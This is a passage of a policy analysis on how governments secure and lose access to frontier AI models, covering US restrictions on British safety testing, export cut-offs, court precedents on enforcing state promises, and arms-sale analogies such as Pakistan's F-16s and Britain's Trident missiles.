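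There is less evidence about OpenAI's compliance than about Anthropic's. OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover three models the companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model the institute had not had access to, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that gap.

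### Why each government wants its own tests

The senior official gave Politico two reasons, which have different consequences for Britain. One was that the United States wants to secure its own systems before American companies share a new model with partners. An official had given the same reason in June for locking down Fable. This reason no longer applies once American defenders have secured those systems, and Britain can then have the model.

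The other reason was that the developers are "American companies", and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This reason could apply indefinitely, since the companies are likely to remain American. It is also hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier work on Fable and Astra, unless American agencies had tested those first too.

Developers keep the period between finishing a model and launching it short. Britain loses little by going second if the American review is quick, but if American agencies use the whole period, Britain can't test the model before release. More than three weeks after Mythos 5.1 launched, the institute still didn't have access to it.

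Washington could also have argued that every additional test site is another place where something can go wrong, and cited the institute's own record. British testers there had run a powerful model without safeguards and with internet access, and it had affected outsiders. The institute has already changed that practice. The argument also supports agreed containment rules more than testing by one country alone.

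Britain's case for early access begins with its own vulnerability to attack. Butcher wrote that the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, the country's main intelligence agencies, had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. The government also planned to use frontier models to defend its own departments. It would want to know what a model can do before attackers have it, and American testers have no particular reason to examine British systems.

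Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and campaign groups on the left and right were asking for its release. An ally that receives only the verdict of such a review may find it hard to trust, because it can't tell what the reviewers looked for. A second tester with its own methods could help settle disputes like the one in June over Fable's safeguards.

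### Why the White House changed its mind

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the restriction and that American developers, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, could again give the institute access to unreleased models. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) attributes the news to the Telegraph alone and adds that neither company nor Trump's representatives had responded to requests for comment.

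Britain almost certainly did not regain access by enforcing a legal right. The published memoranda gave it no such right, and neither Butcher nor The Straits Times mentions British officials invoking one. Britain could in principle make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. That would give it a claim on the companies, but they would then face contradictory instructions from two governments. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was preparing to announce more modest measures in October, which would require operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches related to AI.

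The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying behind the scenes. This is plausible, but the evidence is one newspaper's account of private conversations, and British ministers had an obvious interest in people believing it. British lobbying had also failed completely in June. Britain may have succeeded in the autumn because it asked for less. In June it had wanted an exemption for a whole country, whose users Anthropic had no way to identify. Its autumn request covered only one government body. Granting it added very little to the danger and didn't require Washington to change the rules for anyone else.

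The institute's usefulness probably made that request easier to grant. Anthropic had said it wanted to expand access to international partners "as quickly as possible", and the American testing centre had a formal partnership with the British one. If American officials or companies would be worse off without British testing, Britain has a little of the mutual dependence that can support a promise. But the institute was just as useful in early September, when it had no access to Mythos 5.1, so its usefulness at most shortened the interruption. None of the reports describes the companies pressing Washington to relent.

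American policy may also be changing more broadly. The Straits Times interpreted the decision as a softer American stance on international safety work, and two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. But Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), and Butcher noted that Trump still wanted developers largely to police themselves.

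Another possibility is that the Americans had finished testing. Politico described the request as one to wait for a US review, so access to Mythos 5.1 might have followed in October without the Americans changing their minds. That wouldn't explain the Telegraph's wider claim that developers may again share models before release. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may be true.

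The two explanations have different implications for access to the next model. If Narayan's lobbying secured access this time, future access depends on someone in London being able to do the same again. If access came because the review had ended, Britain should expect to wait again. The reports describe no written commitment from Washington that would rule out another request.

Anthropic and the institute continued to cooperate. On 23 October the company published its assessment of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report by the institute. But Anthropic had released that model in June, so this is weak evidence that British testers have since received unreleased models. Better evidence would be the institute receiving a model before its launch, especially if American agencies had not yet finished their own review.

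## Whether courts can hold a state to a supply promise

The memoranda on AI testing were not binding, so British officials could not have enforced them in court. With a binding promise, they could have sued but might still have lost. Courts in Britain and the United States have long been reluctant to let a government sign away powers it may need in an emergency. American courts have been more willing to make the government pay compensation when it uses those powers.

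### The ship that was promised its release

Towards the end of the First World War, a Swedish shipping company worried that Britain would detain its steamer *Amphitrite* if it called at a British port. The British Legation in Stockholm assured the company in writing that the ship could leave if it brought a cargo of mostly approved goods. The ship came, the authorities refused to let it go, and the company sued for damages. *Fetters on Prerogative Powers* (Perry, 2015) explains that the judge, Rowlatt, found no valid contract. He held in 1921 that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract, but not in matters that concern the welfare of the state, where it must be free to respond to the community's needs when the question arises.

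Rowlatt refused to award the company the money it wanted, so his ruling goes further than a rule that courts won't order a government to release a ship.

The exception for commercial contracts may not protect buyers of AI access, even though a model subscription is an ordinary commercial product. Blackshield (2017), in *Constitutional Issues Affecting Public Private Partnerships*, warns that the exception's exact limits are uncertain. He quotes an Australian judge, Callaway, who thought that the character of the government's discretion mattered, not that of the contract. On that view, a government that sold model access to a foreign hospital could still withdraw that access for security reasons.

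Callaway also answered the argument that a government has already used its discretion by signing. In the *Amphitrite* case, officials could exercise their power only when the time came to release the ship. An export agency could make the same argument about a model that its developer hasn't yet trained.

The British Supreme Court may have weakened the *Amphitrite* rule in 2014, when it let the Foreign Secretary keep a blanket policy of never paying Britons' legal costs abroad. Perry thinks the two decisions conflict and prefers the older approach, because governments hold such powers for the public good and a commitment may turn out to harm it. But the 2014 decision is weak authority for holding a government to a promise it wants to break, because the Foreign Secretary wanted to keep his policy.

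Australian judges have looked more closely at whether the other party can at least get damages when a government doesn't keep its promise. In a 1977 case about airline competition, Justice Mason considered a contract made at a high level of government that affects the powers of an agency that didn't sign it. He thought the agency must stay free to use its powers, but that the other party might get damages. An access agreement signed by a head of government and later overridden by an export agency would be much like the contract he described.

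Critics of Mason's suggestion object that officials will hesitate to use their powers if they know they may have to pay damages, so the contract still restrains them. For a recipient of AI access, that hesitation is the whole purpose of the agreement, which serves as a commitment device.

The builders of Sydney's Cross City Tunnel tried to avoid this objection. Their contract said the road authority's discretion remained unfettered, but a separate clause promised compensation if the authority's decisions hurt the tunnel's profits. Blackshield doubts that this makes much difference in principle, but he thinks such a clause is easier to defend the closer the payment is to reasonable compensation. The tunnel's owners had instead secured a very high return based on unrealistic traffic forecasts. For an access agreement, a payment close to the recipient's actual loss would be safer in court, and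 Williamson's model of pledged assets supports about the same amount on economic grounds.

Blackshield regards a contract written into a statute as the most secure kind available, although a later parliament can still repeal the statute.

### Who pays when the government changes the rules

American law begins from a similar principle. In December 1919 a New York buyer named Horowitz bid for surplus silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it within a day or two of his instructions. He resold the silk in January and asked for shipment in February, but another government agency, the Railroad Administration, had put an embargo on silk freight. The silk reached New York around 12 March, after the price had collapsed. His customer refused it, and he lost $10,811.84.

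In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), the US Supreme Court rejected Horowitz's claim. It reasoned that the government acts both as a contractor and as a sovereign. A private seller would not have been liable for a public embargo, so the government as seller was not liable either, as long as the sovereign act was "public and general". This became known as the sovereign acts doctrine.

Seventy years later, the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp* (1996) showed how a contract can overcome that defence. In the 1980s hundreds of savings banks, called thrifts, failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier banks and investors to take over the failing thrifts. In return, they let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill" towards their required capital reserves. This goodwill was the amount by which the purchase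 price exceeded the value of the identifiable assets. In 1989 Congress forbade this practice. Regulators seized and liquidated two of the three thrifts in the case, and the third survived only by raising private capital.

Seven of the nine justices held that the government owed damages, though they disagreed about why. Justice Souter, in the leading opinion, said the contracts settled who would bear the cost if Congress changed the law, but left Congress free to change it. Under an old rule, a government surrenders a sovereign power only if it does so in unmistakable terms. Souter thought the rule did not apply here, because the government would not surrender any power by paying damages.

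He described a range of contracts. At one end is a contract to buy food for the army, which limits no sovereign power. At the other is a promised tax exemption, where refunding the tax as damages would have the same effect as not taxing. Compensation for a lost AI service seems to fall between the two, like the thrifts' claims, because the customer would get money but the export order would stay in force and the model would stay unavailable.

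Justice Scalia, joined by two others, found Souter's distinction artificial because almost any contract can be redescribed as a promise to pay if one doesn't perform. He sided with the thrifts because he thought the government had unmistakably promised them particular treatment. A recipient can satisfy both opinions by getting an explicit promise in the contract that the supplier government will pay if it restricts access.

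The government also relied on *Horowitz*. Souter answered that even a general law would not excuse the government, because the parties had foreseen regulatory change and had made the contract partly to allocate that risk. Lutnick's June letter would have been an even weaker basis for this defence. It went to a single company about two models, and *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer 2026) pointed out that the government had not made it public. The government's lawyers could reply that the letter was general in a sense, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

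*Winstar* is the best precedent a recipient has, but it would be hard to use. The US government must be a party to the contract, and the customers who lost access to Fable had contracts only with Anthropic or a reseller. The official who signs also needs authority to promise the money, and US agencies generally cannot offer open-ended indemnities without permission from Congress.

Litigation is also slow. Congress changed the thrift rules in 1989, and the justices ruled in 1996. Suppose the 6 billion dollar pledge in the earlier invented example were instead a claim for damages, with an even chance of success and payment after seven years. At the same 10% discount rate, it would be worth 6 × 0.5 / 1.1⁷, or about 1.5 billion dollars today. The total cost of breaking the promise would fall from 14 billion to 9.5 billion, and a government facing a temptation of 12 billion would break it. A government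 that looks only four years ahead would ignore the damages.

### If the promise is a treaty

Most contract suits against the American government go to the Court of Federal Claims, and Congress has barred that court from hearing claims that depend on a treaty. A foreign government that chooses a treaty because it is a more solemn promise than a contract may therefore lose the *Winstar* remedy.

When a treaty and a US statute conflict, American courts follow whichever is later. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), a case brought by New York merchants who had paid $21,936 in duty, under protest, on sugar from the Dominican Republic. A treaty promised Dominican goods duties no higher than those on similar goods from anywhere else, and Hawaiian sugar was entering free. The Court found no breach, because Hawaii had given something in return for its exemption. It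 added that the merchants would have lost anyway, because the tariff act was later than the treaty. The Court said that "the courts can afford no redress" to a dissatisfied country, which could instead complain to the president or take measures of its own.

This rule can also help a recipient. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the Senate approved an access treaty in 2027 that courts could apply directly, the treaty, as the later law, should prevail over the 2018 Act until Congress legislated again. But judges try to read a treaty and a statute so that both have effect, and the government would surely argue that a general promise of access leaves room for emergency controls.

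The condition that courts could apply the promise directly is also hard to meet, as Mexico discovered. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and that the prisoners were entitled to a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused to reopen the case of one of the prisoners, José Ernesto Medellín, who was on death row for murder.

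In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international duty to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, but held that Texas courts did not have to enforce it. Texas executed Medellín that August. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority interpreted those words as a commitment to future political action. The Charter's only remedy is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority also held that the president could not turn the duty into domestic law by memorandum, because making law is Congress's job.

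The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that the United States had meanwhile withdrawn from the protocol that gave the court in The Hague jurisdiction over such disputes. An access treaty with a similar arbitration clause would therefore need a long notice period for withdrawal. Otherwise, the supplier could leave as soon as it expected to lose a case.

A president who wanted to honour an access treaty would have an easier time than Bush did, because export officials, unlike Texan judges, work for the president. *Medellín* matters more to a recipient when the president breaks the promise. To have any chance in an American court, the recipient would need treaty language that plainly creates enforceable rights, or an act of Congress that puts the treaty into effect.

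### The security exception in trade law

Even where an international tribunal has jurisdiction, the agreement may contain an exception that excuses the cut-off. The usual model for such an exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. It allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". Hosted access to a model is more naturally a service than a good, but the parallel treaty on services contains nearly the same exception.

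Governments disagreed for decades about whether the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the state that invokes the exception. A panel of the World Trade Organization (WTO) first ruled on this in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods in transit to Central Asia. Russia said the panel had no authority to review the matter, but the panel held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. It also held that a state may largely define its own security interests, but must do so in good faith, and that its measures must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test.

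The United States did worse in December 2022, when WTO panels ruled against its tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It had imposed them in 2018, citing national security, and China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had complained. The panels found that the global glut of metal Washington was worried about was not an emergency in international relations. American officials denied that the WTO could second-guess them and kept the tariffs. In January 2023 they appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of its judges. Because the appeal could not be heard, the pan reports were left without legal force.

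The June order would have been difficult to defend under the panels' reasoning. A way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards is dangerous, but it isn't obviously an emergency between states. The officials' suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos would have been a better argument, although it is a weak reason for cutting off Canada.

An ally could not have got a ruling in time anyway. Ukraine waited more than two years for its panel report and the steel complainants waited about four, while Fable was unavailable for 18 days. WTO remedies also put pressure on a state to withdraw a measure but do not normally compensate anyone for past losses, so a state that ends a short cut-off before the panel reports pays nothing.

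An access agreement could use a narrower exception that lists the dangers that justify suspension and leaves out the words "it considers", so that arbitrators would decide whether one of those dangers existed. A supplier's security agencies would have reason to object, because they might have to show secret evidence to foreigners or explain a bypass that they want nobody to copy.

### What the customer's contract allows

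Most people who lost access to Fable had only a provider's standard terms. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let the company suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits providing the service, or if one of its vendors, including the cloud company, cuts off something the service requires.

OpenAI's terms of March 2023 allowed it to end the agreement to comply with "law or government requests". The word "requests" matters, given how Washington dealt with OpenAI in 2026, because it allows a company to drop a customer when an official asks it to. A large buyer could reasonably insist on removing the word, so that the provider must at least wait for a legal obligation.

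A supply contract could not reasonably require a provider to break the law. The Commerce Department had threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties, and no court would have ordered the company to risk them for a customer. Governments negotiating large contracts can still ask for advance notice where the law permits it, a refund of prepaid fees, continued service on older models and help in moving to another supplier. These terms would reduce the damage from a cut-off but would not make one less likely.

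### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued the government in June, is an American company that builds litigation software and used Fable to build and run its platform. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a "contractual right and license" to use the model and that the directive exceeded the Commerce Department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion signalled it would also seek an injunction.

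Someone harmed by a federal agency can ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will ask whether the agency followed the right process and had adequate reasons. The US Code's *Administrative procedure* section on export controls exempts the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 Act from this review, and also from the usual duty to give public notice and invite comments on new rules. An older export statute contained a similar exemption, and ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable".

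The case for this is that an official who learns that a dangerous technology is leaking abroad cannot spend months collecting comments, and a judge is poorly placed to assess classified intelligence about who is trying to get it. But it can harm companies that officials have misjudged. Moloney (2025) complains that decisions about the department's blacklist of foreign companies often lack transparency and involve long delays.

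A company can still argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning outside its legal powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this after the department blacklisted it over forced labour, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). A challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. It is not enough to show that the agency got the facts wrong or interpreted an unclear law too broadly.

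Legion had a better argument than Changji Esquel. The limits of the department's power depend on whether remote use of a model is an export, and the department's own published opinions suggested that it is not. But those opinions are not a statute, and government lawyers can argue that "export" is unclear. Legion might have had a stronger argument if the department had skipped the notice process that Congress prescribed for identifying emerging technologies, because that process is closer to a specific statutory command.

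The case ended before a judge ruled on any of these questions. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion filed, and the company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". American courts will sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and each episode is too short to litigate, but Legion had little reason to pay to argue for this exception once it had its model back.

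Courts have examined Washington's treatment of Anthropic more closely where Congress allowed it. Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it blacklisted the company earlier in the year. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. Lin could make these findings because the government had to hand over the evidence behind its decision. She described that record as "slim" in her order, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

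Unlike Lin, an appeals court ruled against Anthropic in September, in a separate, narrower case over the same dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided panel thought the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's ruling came six months after the blacklisting. A foreign customer challenging an export order would have a weaker right to see the government's reasons than Anthropic had.

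## Arms sales and the supplier's right to stop delivery

Governments that buy American weapons run the same risk as the customers who lost access to Fable. US law requires every government-to-government arms contract to let Washington cancel before delivery, so buyers accept this risk in writing. Allies still sign these contracts, even though the United States has stopped deliveries to several buyers. Britain, which buys its submarine missiles from the United States, has kept its supply since the 1960s.

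### What the buyer signs

In a Foreign Military Sale, the buyer deals with the US government rather than the manufacturer. DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions*, a textbook chapter from the Pentagon's school for arms-sales staff, describes the steps. The foreign government sends a letter of request. The Pentagon replies with a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which gives estimated prices and delivery dates and expires on a stated date. If the buyer signs in time and pays a deposit, the Pentagon orders the weapons from a company on much the same contract terms it uses when buying for its own forces.

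Every country gets the same standard terms. The United States promises only its "best efforts" to deliver at the stated price and time, so it is not in default if it fails. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs these sales, sets out the terms in its *Update of Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* (2010), which obliges the buyer to pay the full cost even if that exceeds the estimate. Switzerland faced this obligation in 2025, when Washington asked for up to 1.3 billion dollars more for 36 F-35 fighters that the Swiss government believed it had bought at a fixed price.

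Section 42(e) of the Arms Export Control Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires each contract to allow the United States to cancel or suspend it "under unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest so requires". The standard terms are slightly stricter, since the circumstances must be unusual *and* compelling, and the right ends on delivery. The two governments agree to settle disagreements, including over whether the circumstances qualify, by consultation and not to take them to an international tribunal or third party. DSCA's *Basic Retransfer Assurances and Foreign Military Sales Case Standard Terms and Conditions*, the current template for countries that buy jointly, contains the same rule.

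A foreign government can also buy directly from an American company, which needs an export licence. The secretary of state may revoke that licence without notice whenever he thinks it advisable, a power at least as broad as the one Lutnick claimed in June. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales to Pakistan* (2009) adds that Congress can stop any sale by passing a law, and that the US government can halt a valid contract without finding that the buyer misused weapons from earlier sales.

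Section 42(e) also authorises refunds and damages, but Congress still has to appropriate the money. According to the textbook, a buyer whose order the United States cancels may not get everything back, and the two governments will generally have to negotiate a political settlement. A buyer that cancels its own order is responsible for the resulting costs. Thailand gave up an order for F/A-18 fighters in 1998 and got back none of the 75 million dollars it had paid, according to Arms Control Association's *Thailand Cancels F/A-18 Buy; Pakistan May Sue* (1998). It avoided a further 250 million dollars in payments because the US Marine Corps took the jets.

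The supplier has a good reason to want the right to stop delivery. By the time of Iran's revolution in 1979, the United States had delivered 79 of the 80 F-14 fighters that the Shah had ordered. A hostile government inherited those 79, and the United States kept the last one. A government that could not stop a delivery would probably sell less, or sell only to countries it felt sure would stay friendly for decades.

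### Pakistan's F-16s

Under the Pressler amendment of 1985, the United States could continue military sales and aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Pakistan still ordered 71 F-16s in 1988 and 1989, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify, and the United States withheld 28 jets.

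Pakistan had paid 658 million dollars for the undelivered F-16s, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Repay Pakistan for Undelivered F-16s* (1998). Fair (2011), in *The U.S.-Pakistan F-16 fiasco*, writes that Pakistan kept paying after the embargo began, until 1993, by some reports because Pentagon officials assured it that this would secure the aircraft. The United States also charged Pakistan 50,000 dollars a month to store and maintain the jets in the Arizona desert. Senator Larry Pressler, the amendment's sponsor, gave a different breakdown in *Pakistan and the F-16's* (1995), telling the Senate that Pakistan had paid about 650 million dollars for 17 of the jets and that American military credits had covered the other 11. According to an analysis he put in the record, about 150 million dollars of those credits were also paid out after the sanctions began.

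The refund took so long partly because the money had already gone to Lockheed Martin and its suppliers, FlightGlobal reported, and officials had not yet drafted a bill to replace it. Washington tried to resell the jets, but opposition in Congress helped sink a $160 million deal with Indonesia, and Pakistan prepared to sue.

The two governments settled in December 1998, eight years after the embargo began. Under the terms in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998), Pakistan dropped a claim of $463.7 million in return for $324.6 million from the Judgment Fund (which the Treasury uses to settle legal disputes), a separate refund of about $2.3 million, and up to $140 million in goods, including $60 million worth of wheat. The United States had repaid $157 million earlier, so Pakistan recovered about $484 million in cash, or 74% of its $658 million. Counting the full $140 million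 in goods at face value raises this to 95%. Pakistan received no compensation for the eight years it spent without the money or the aircraft.

The threat of a lawsuit probably helped, because the Judgment Fund can pay legal settlements without a new vote in Congress. A legal claim therefore gave President Clinton a way to pay that a diplomatic complaint would not have. Pakistan's air chief, Parvaiz Mehdi Qureshi, told Lewis, a reporter for FlightGlobal, that the result was "something out of nothing" and that a court case might have taken longer and brought in less. His air force still had no new fighters, while its main rival was modernising.

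Fair blames Pakistan's leaders. The American ambassador had repeatedly warned them what would follow from building a bomb, and Pakistan's own foreign ministry had been involved in getting the amendment passed, because it allowed aid to continue for the time being. Pressler said that Pakistan bought the jets with its "eyes open". Pakistan did know the condition, but it was much harder to know when a president would enforce it. Fair writes that aid continued while parts of the US government increasingly believed Pakistan had crossed the nuclear threshold, and that Bush refused to certify once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and American interest in the region had lapsed.

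### Turkey's F-35s

Turkey appears to have had better protection because it helped make the F-35. It joined the programme in 2002 and planned to buy as many as 100 of the aircraft. According to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026), Turkish companies made more than 900 components and had six or seven per cent of the industrial work. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about 2.5 billion dollars. American officials feared that Russia would learn from the S-400's radar how to detect the F-35.

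The White House removed Turkey from the F-35 programme on 17 July 2019, after the first parts of the Russian S-400 system arrived. Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected in its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) that Washington had never answered its proposal for a working group with NATO to examine the technical risk. Pentagon official Ellen Lord said Turkey would also lose more than 9 billion dollars in projected work over the life of the programme, according to Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019).

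Turkey's contribution gave the United States only a small reason to hesitate. Lord estimated that moving the work elsewhere would cost 500 to 600 million dollars. The Pentagon qualified other manufacturers, and Turkish production had largely ended by 2022. Mutual dependence can restrain a supplier only if the recipient provides something the supplier cannot replace within a few years at a tolerable price.

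Formal ownership did not help Turkey much either. Turkey took delivery of its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but the aircraft stayed in the United States for pilot training. Six such jets are still in storage there. The US Air Force took over eight more intended for Turkey, according to the defence publisher Janes. Turkey says it paid 1.3 to 1.4 billion dollars, and Briefly's *Rearming a Fractured Ally* repeats that figure. None of the recent accounts of the dispute describes a refund.

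President Trump now wants to sell Turkey the F-35 but has had trouble doing so. In December 2019 Congress barred any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while Turkey has the S-400. In July 2026 Trump said he would lift separate sanctions dating from 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*), but Semafor's *‘At a standstill’* (2026) found the sale stalled in August. In October Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the sale could not proceed until Turkey met the legal conditions (Manuel, 2026, *US Reaffirms Conditions for Turkey’s F-35 Jet Transfer*).

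On 1 December Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to get rid of the S-400s, but the State Department told Newdick that its position on Turkey's eligibility had not changed. Neither government has named a country that will take the missiles, and even after a handover the administration would have to certify it to Congress and wait. The dispute is still unresolved after more than seven years. The law restricting Trump shows that Congress can limit a president's power over exports quite effectively, though in this case the law prevents him from delivering.

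### France refunds Russia

Russia got a much better refund from France than Pakistan got from the United States. In 2011 Russia agreed to buy two Mistral-class helicopter carriers for 1.2 billion euros, with the first due in autumn 2014. In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea, and it then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. The European Union imposed an arms embargo that summer but exempted existing contracts, so France could still lawfully deliver the ships. The United States, Poland and the Baltic states urged France not to deliver them. In November President François Hollande suspended delivery of the first ship until further notice.

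The two governments ended the contract in August 2015, just over eight months later. France paid Russia 949.7 million euros. About 893 million of this was a refund of Russia's advance payments, and the rest covered expenses such as training the crews. France took full ownership of the ships and within weeks agreed to sell both to Egypt for about 950 million euros.

That sale probably explains much of the difference from Pakistan's case. France could afford to refund Russia quickly because another navy wanted the ships, while Washington spent years failing to find a buyer for 28 ageing jets. France also had other arms customers to reassure, and they seem to have been satisfied, since Egypt, India and Qatar all agreed to buy French Rafale fighters in the first half of 2015, before the Russian dispute was resolved. A supplier that stops one delivery for a reason its other customers accept may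 lose very little trade.

An AI provider could refund a customer even more easily than an arms supplier could, because it can sell the freed computing time to someone else the same day. But the refund would not cover what the customer had spent building its systems around the model.

### After delivery

American cancellation clauses stop applying once the buyer has the weapon, but modern weapons still depend on their maker's support. Nineteen governments have agreed to buy the F-35, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). Their aircraft depend on mission data files, which help the jet's sensors recognise enemy radars and missiles. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare these files for most foreign operators. Owners also manage maintenance through an American-run computer network and draw spare parts from a Pentagon-controlled pool.

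In March 2025 European politicians began asking whether Washington could switch off their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office answered that there was no "kill switch", and no public evidence contradicts it. If Washington withheld parts and updates, the effect would be gradual, with fewer jets able to fly each month and crews knowing less and less about new threats. Some buyers have reduced their dependence on the United States. Israel negotiated the right to install its own electronic systems and do much of its own maintenance, and Britain and Australia help to run the laboratory that programmes their aircraft.

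The question arose because Ukraine had just lost a service that the United States could stop at once. On 28 February 2025, Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office. The United States paused military aid three days later, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar then disabled Ukrainian accounts on a US government imagery programme. The United States resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

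Weapons already in Ukraine still worked that week, though Ukrainian forces had less warning of attacks and less help finding distant targets. Russian troops retook most of the Ukrainian-held part of Russia's Kursk region at about the same time. Their offensive had begun before the pause, so it is hard to say how much difference the missing intelligence made.

Of these stoppages, this one most resembles a cut-off from hosted access, because the supplier had nothing to repossess and a private company carried out part of the order by disabling accounts. But the motive differed from the one officials gave for shutting off Fable. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, described the pause as a way to get Kyiv's attention, and nobody claimed that Ukraine had become a dangerous user of satellite pictures. A recipient that negotiates terms only for security emergencies would have no protection against a supplier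 that suspends service to win an unrelated dispute.

### Britain's submarine missiles

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 to develop the atomic bomb together, and British scientists worked on it in America. Congress broke that agreement in 1946 by making it illegal to share nuclear secrets with any other country. Most members didn't know about the agreement because it was secret. Britain built its own atomic bomb, tested it in 1952, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress reopened cooperation with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, a condition only Britain met.

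The resulting Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 allows the two countries to exchange weapon designs, submarine reactor technology and nuclear material. The part on material had an expiry date, which the governments had to keep extending, most recently for ten years at a time. In 2024 they removed the date, which made the whole agreement indefinite.

A second crisis arose over Skybolt, an American ballistic missile designed to be launched from bombers. In 1960 President Eisenhower agreed to sell it to Britain if the United States succeeded in developing it. Britain gave up its own missile, Blue Streak, and let American missile submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland. Skybolt then failed several tests and its cost rose. When the Kennedy administration cancelled it at the end of 1962, Britain risked having no modern way to deliver its warheads.

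Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met Kennedy in the Bahamas that December and obtained a better weapon, the submarine-launched Polaris. Under the Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963, Britain bought the missiles and paid an extra 5% towards their development. It built the submarines and warheads itself. The governments extended the agreement to Polaris's successor, Trident, in the early 1980s. Britain bought title to 58 Trident missiles in a pool that it shares with the US Navy. British submarines collect the missiles from a base at King's Bay, Georgia, and return them there for servicing.

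The arrangement may have lasted so long because both sides gain from it. The United States got a Scottish base at Holy Loch for three decades, some help with development costs, and an ally whose independent force complicates an enemy's planning. The events of 1958 support this explanation, since Congress offered cooperation once Britain had nuclear knowledge worth trading. But the Americans were already using Holy Loch when Kennedy's officials cancelled Skybolt, which wasn't working well, despite Britain's interest in the missile. Mutual benefit explains the quick offer of a replacement better than it explains the cancellation.

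Possession of the missiles gives Britain a different kind of protection. British governments say that a submarine on patrol can fire without American permission or codes, so Washington could disarm it eventually but not immediately. The Trident Commission, an independent British inquiry, concluded in 2014 that the force would probably last for months rather than years if the Americans withdrew all cooperation. That is long enough for negotiations, changes of mind and perhaps an American election. The delay also makes a cut-off a poor way to win a short dispute, because it harms the supplier diplomatically at once but has little effect on the recipient for some time.

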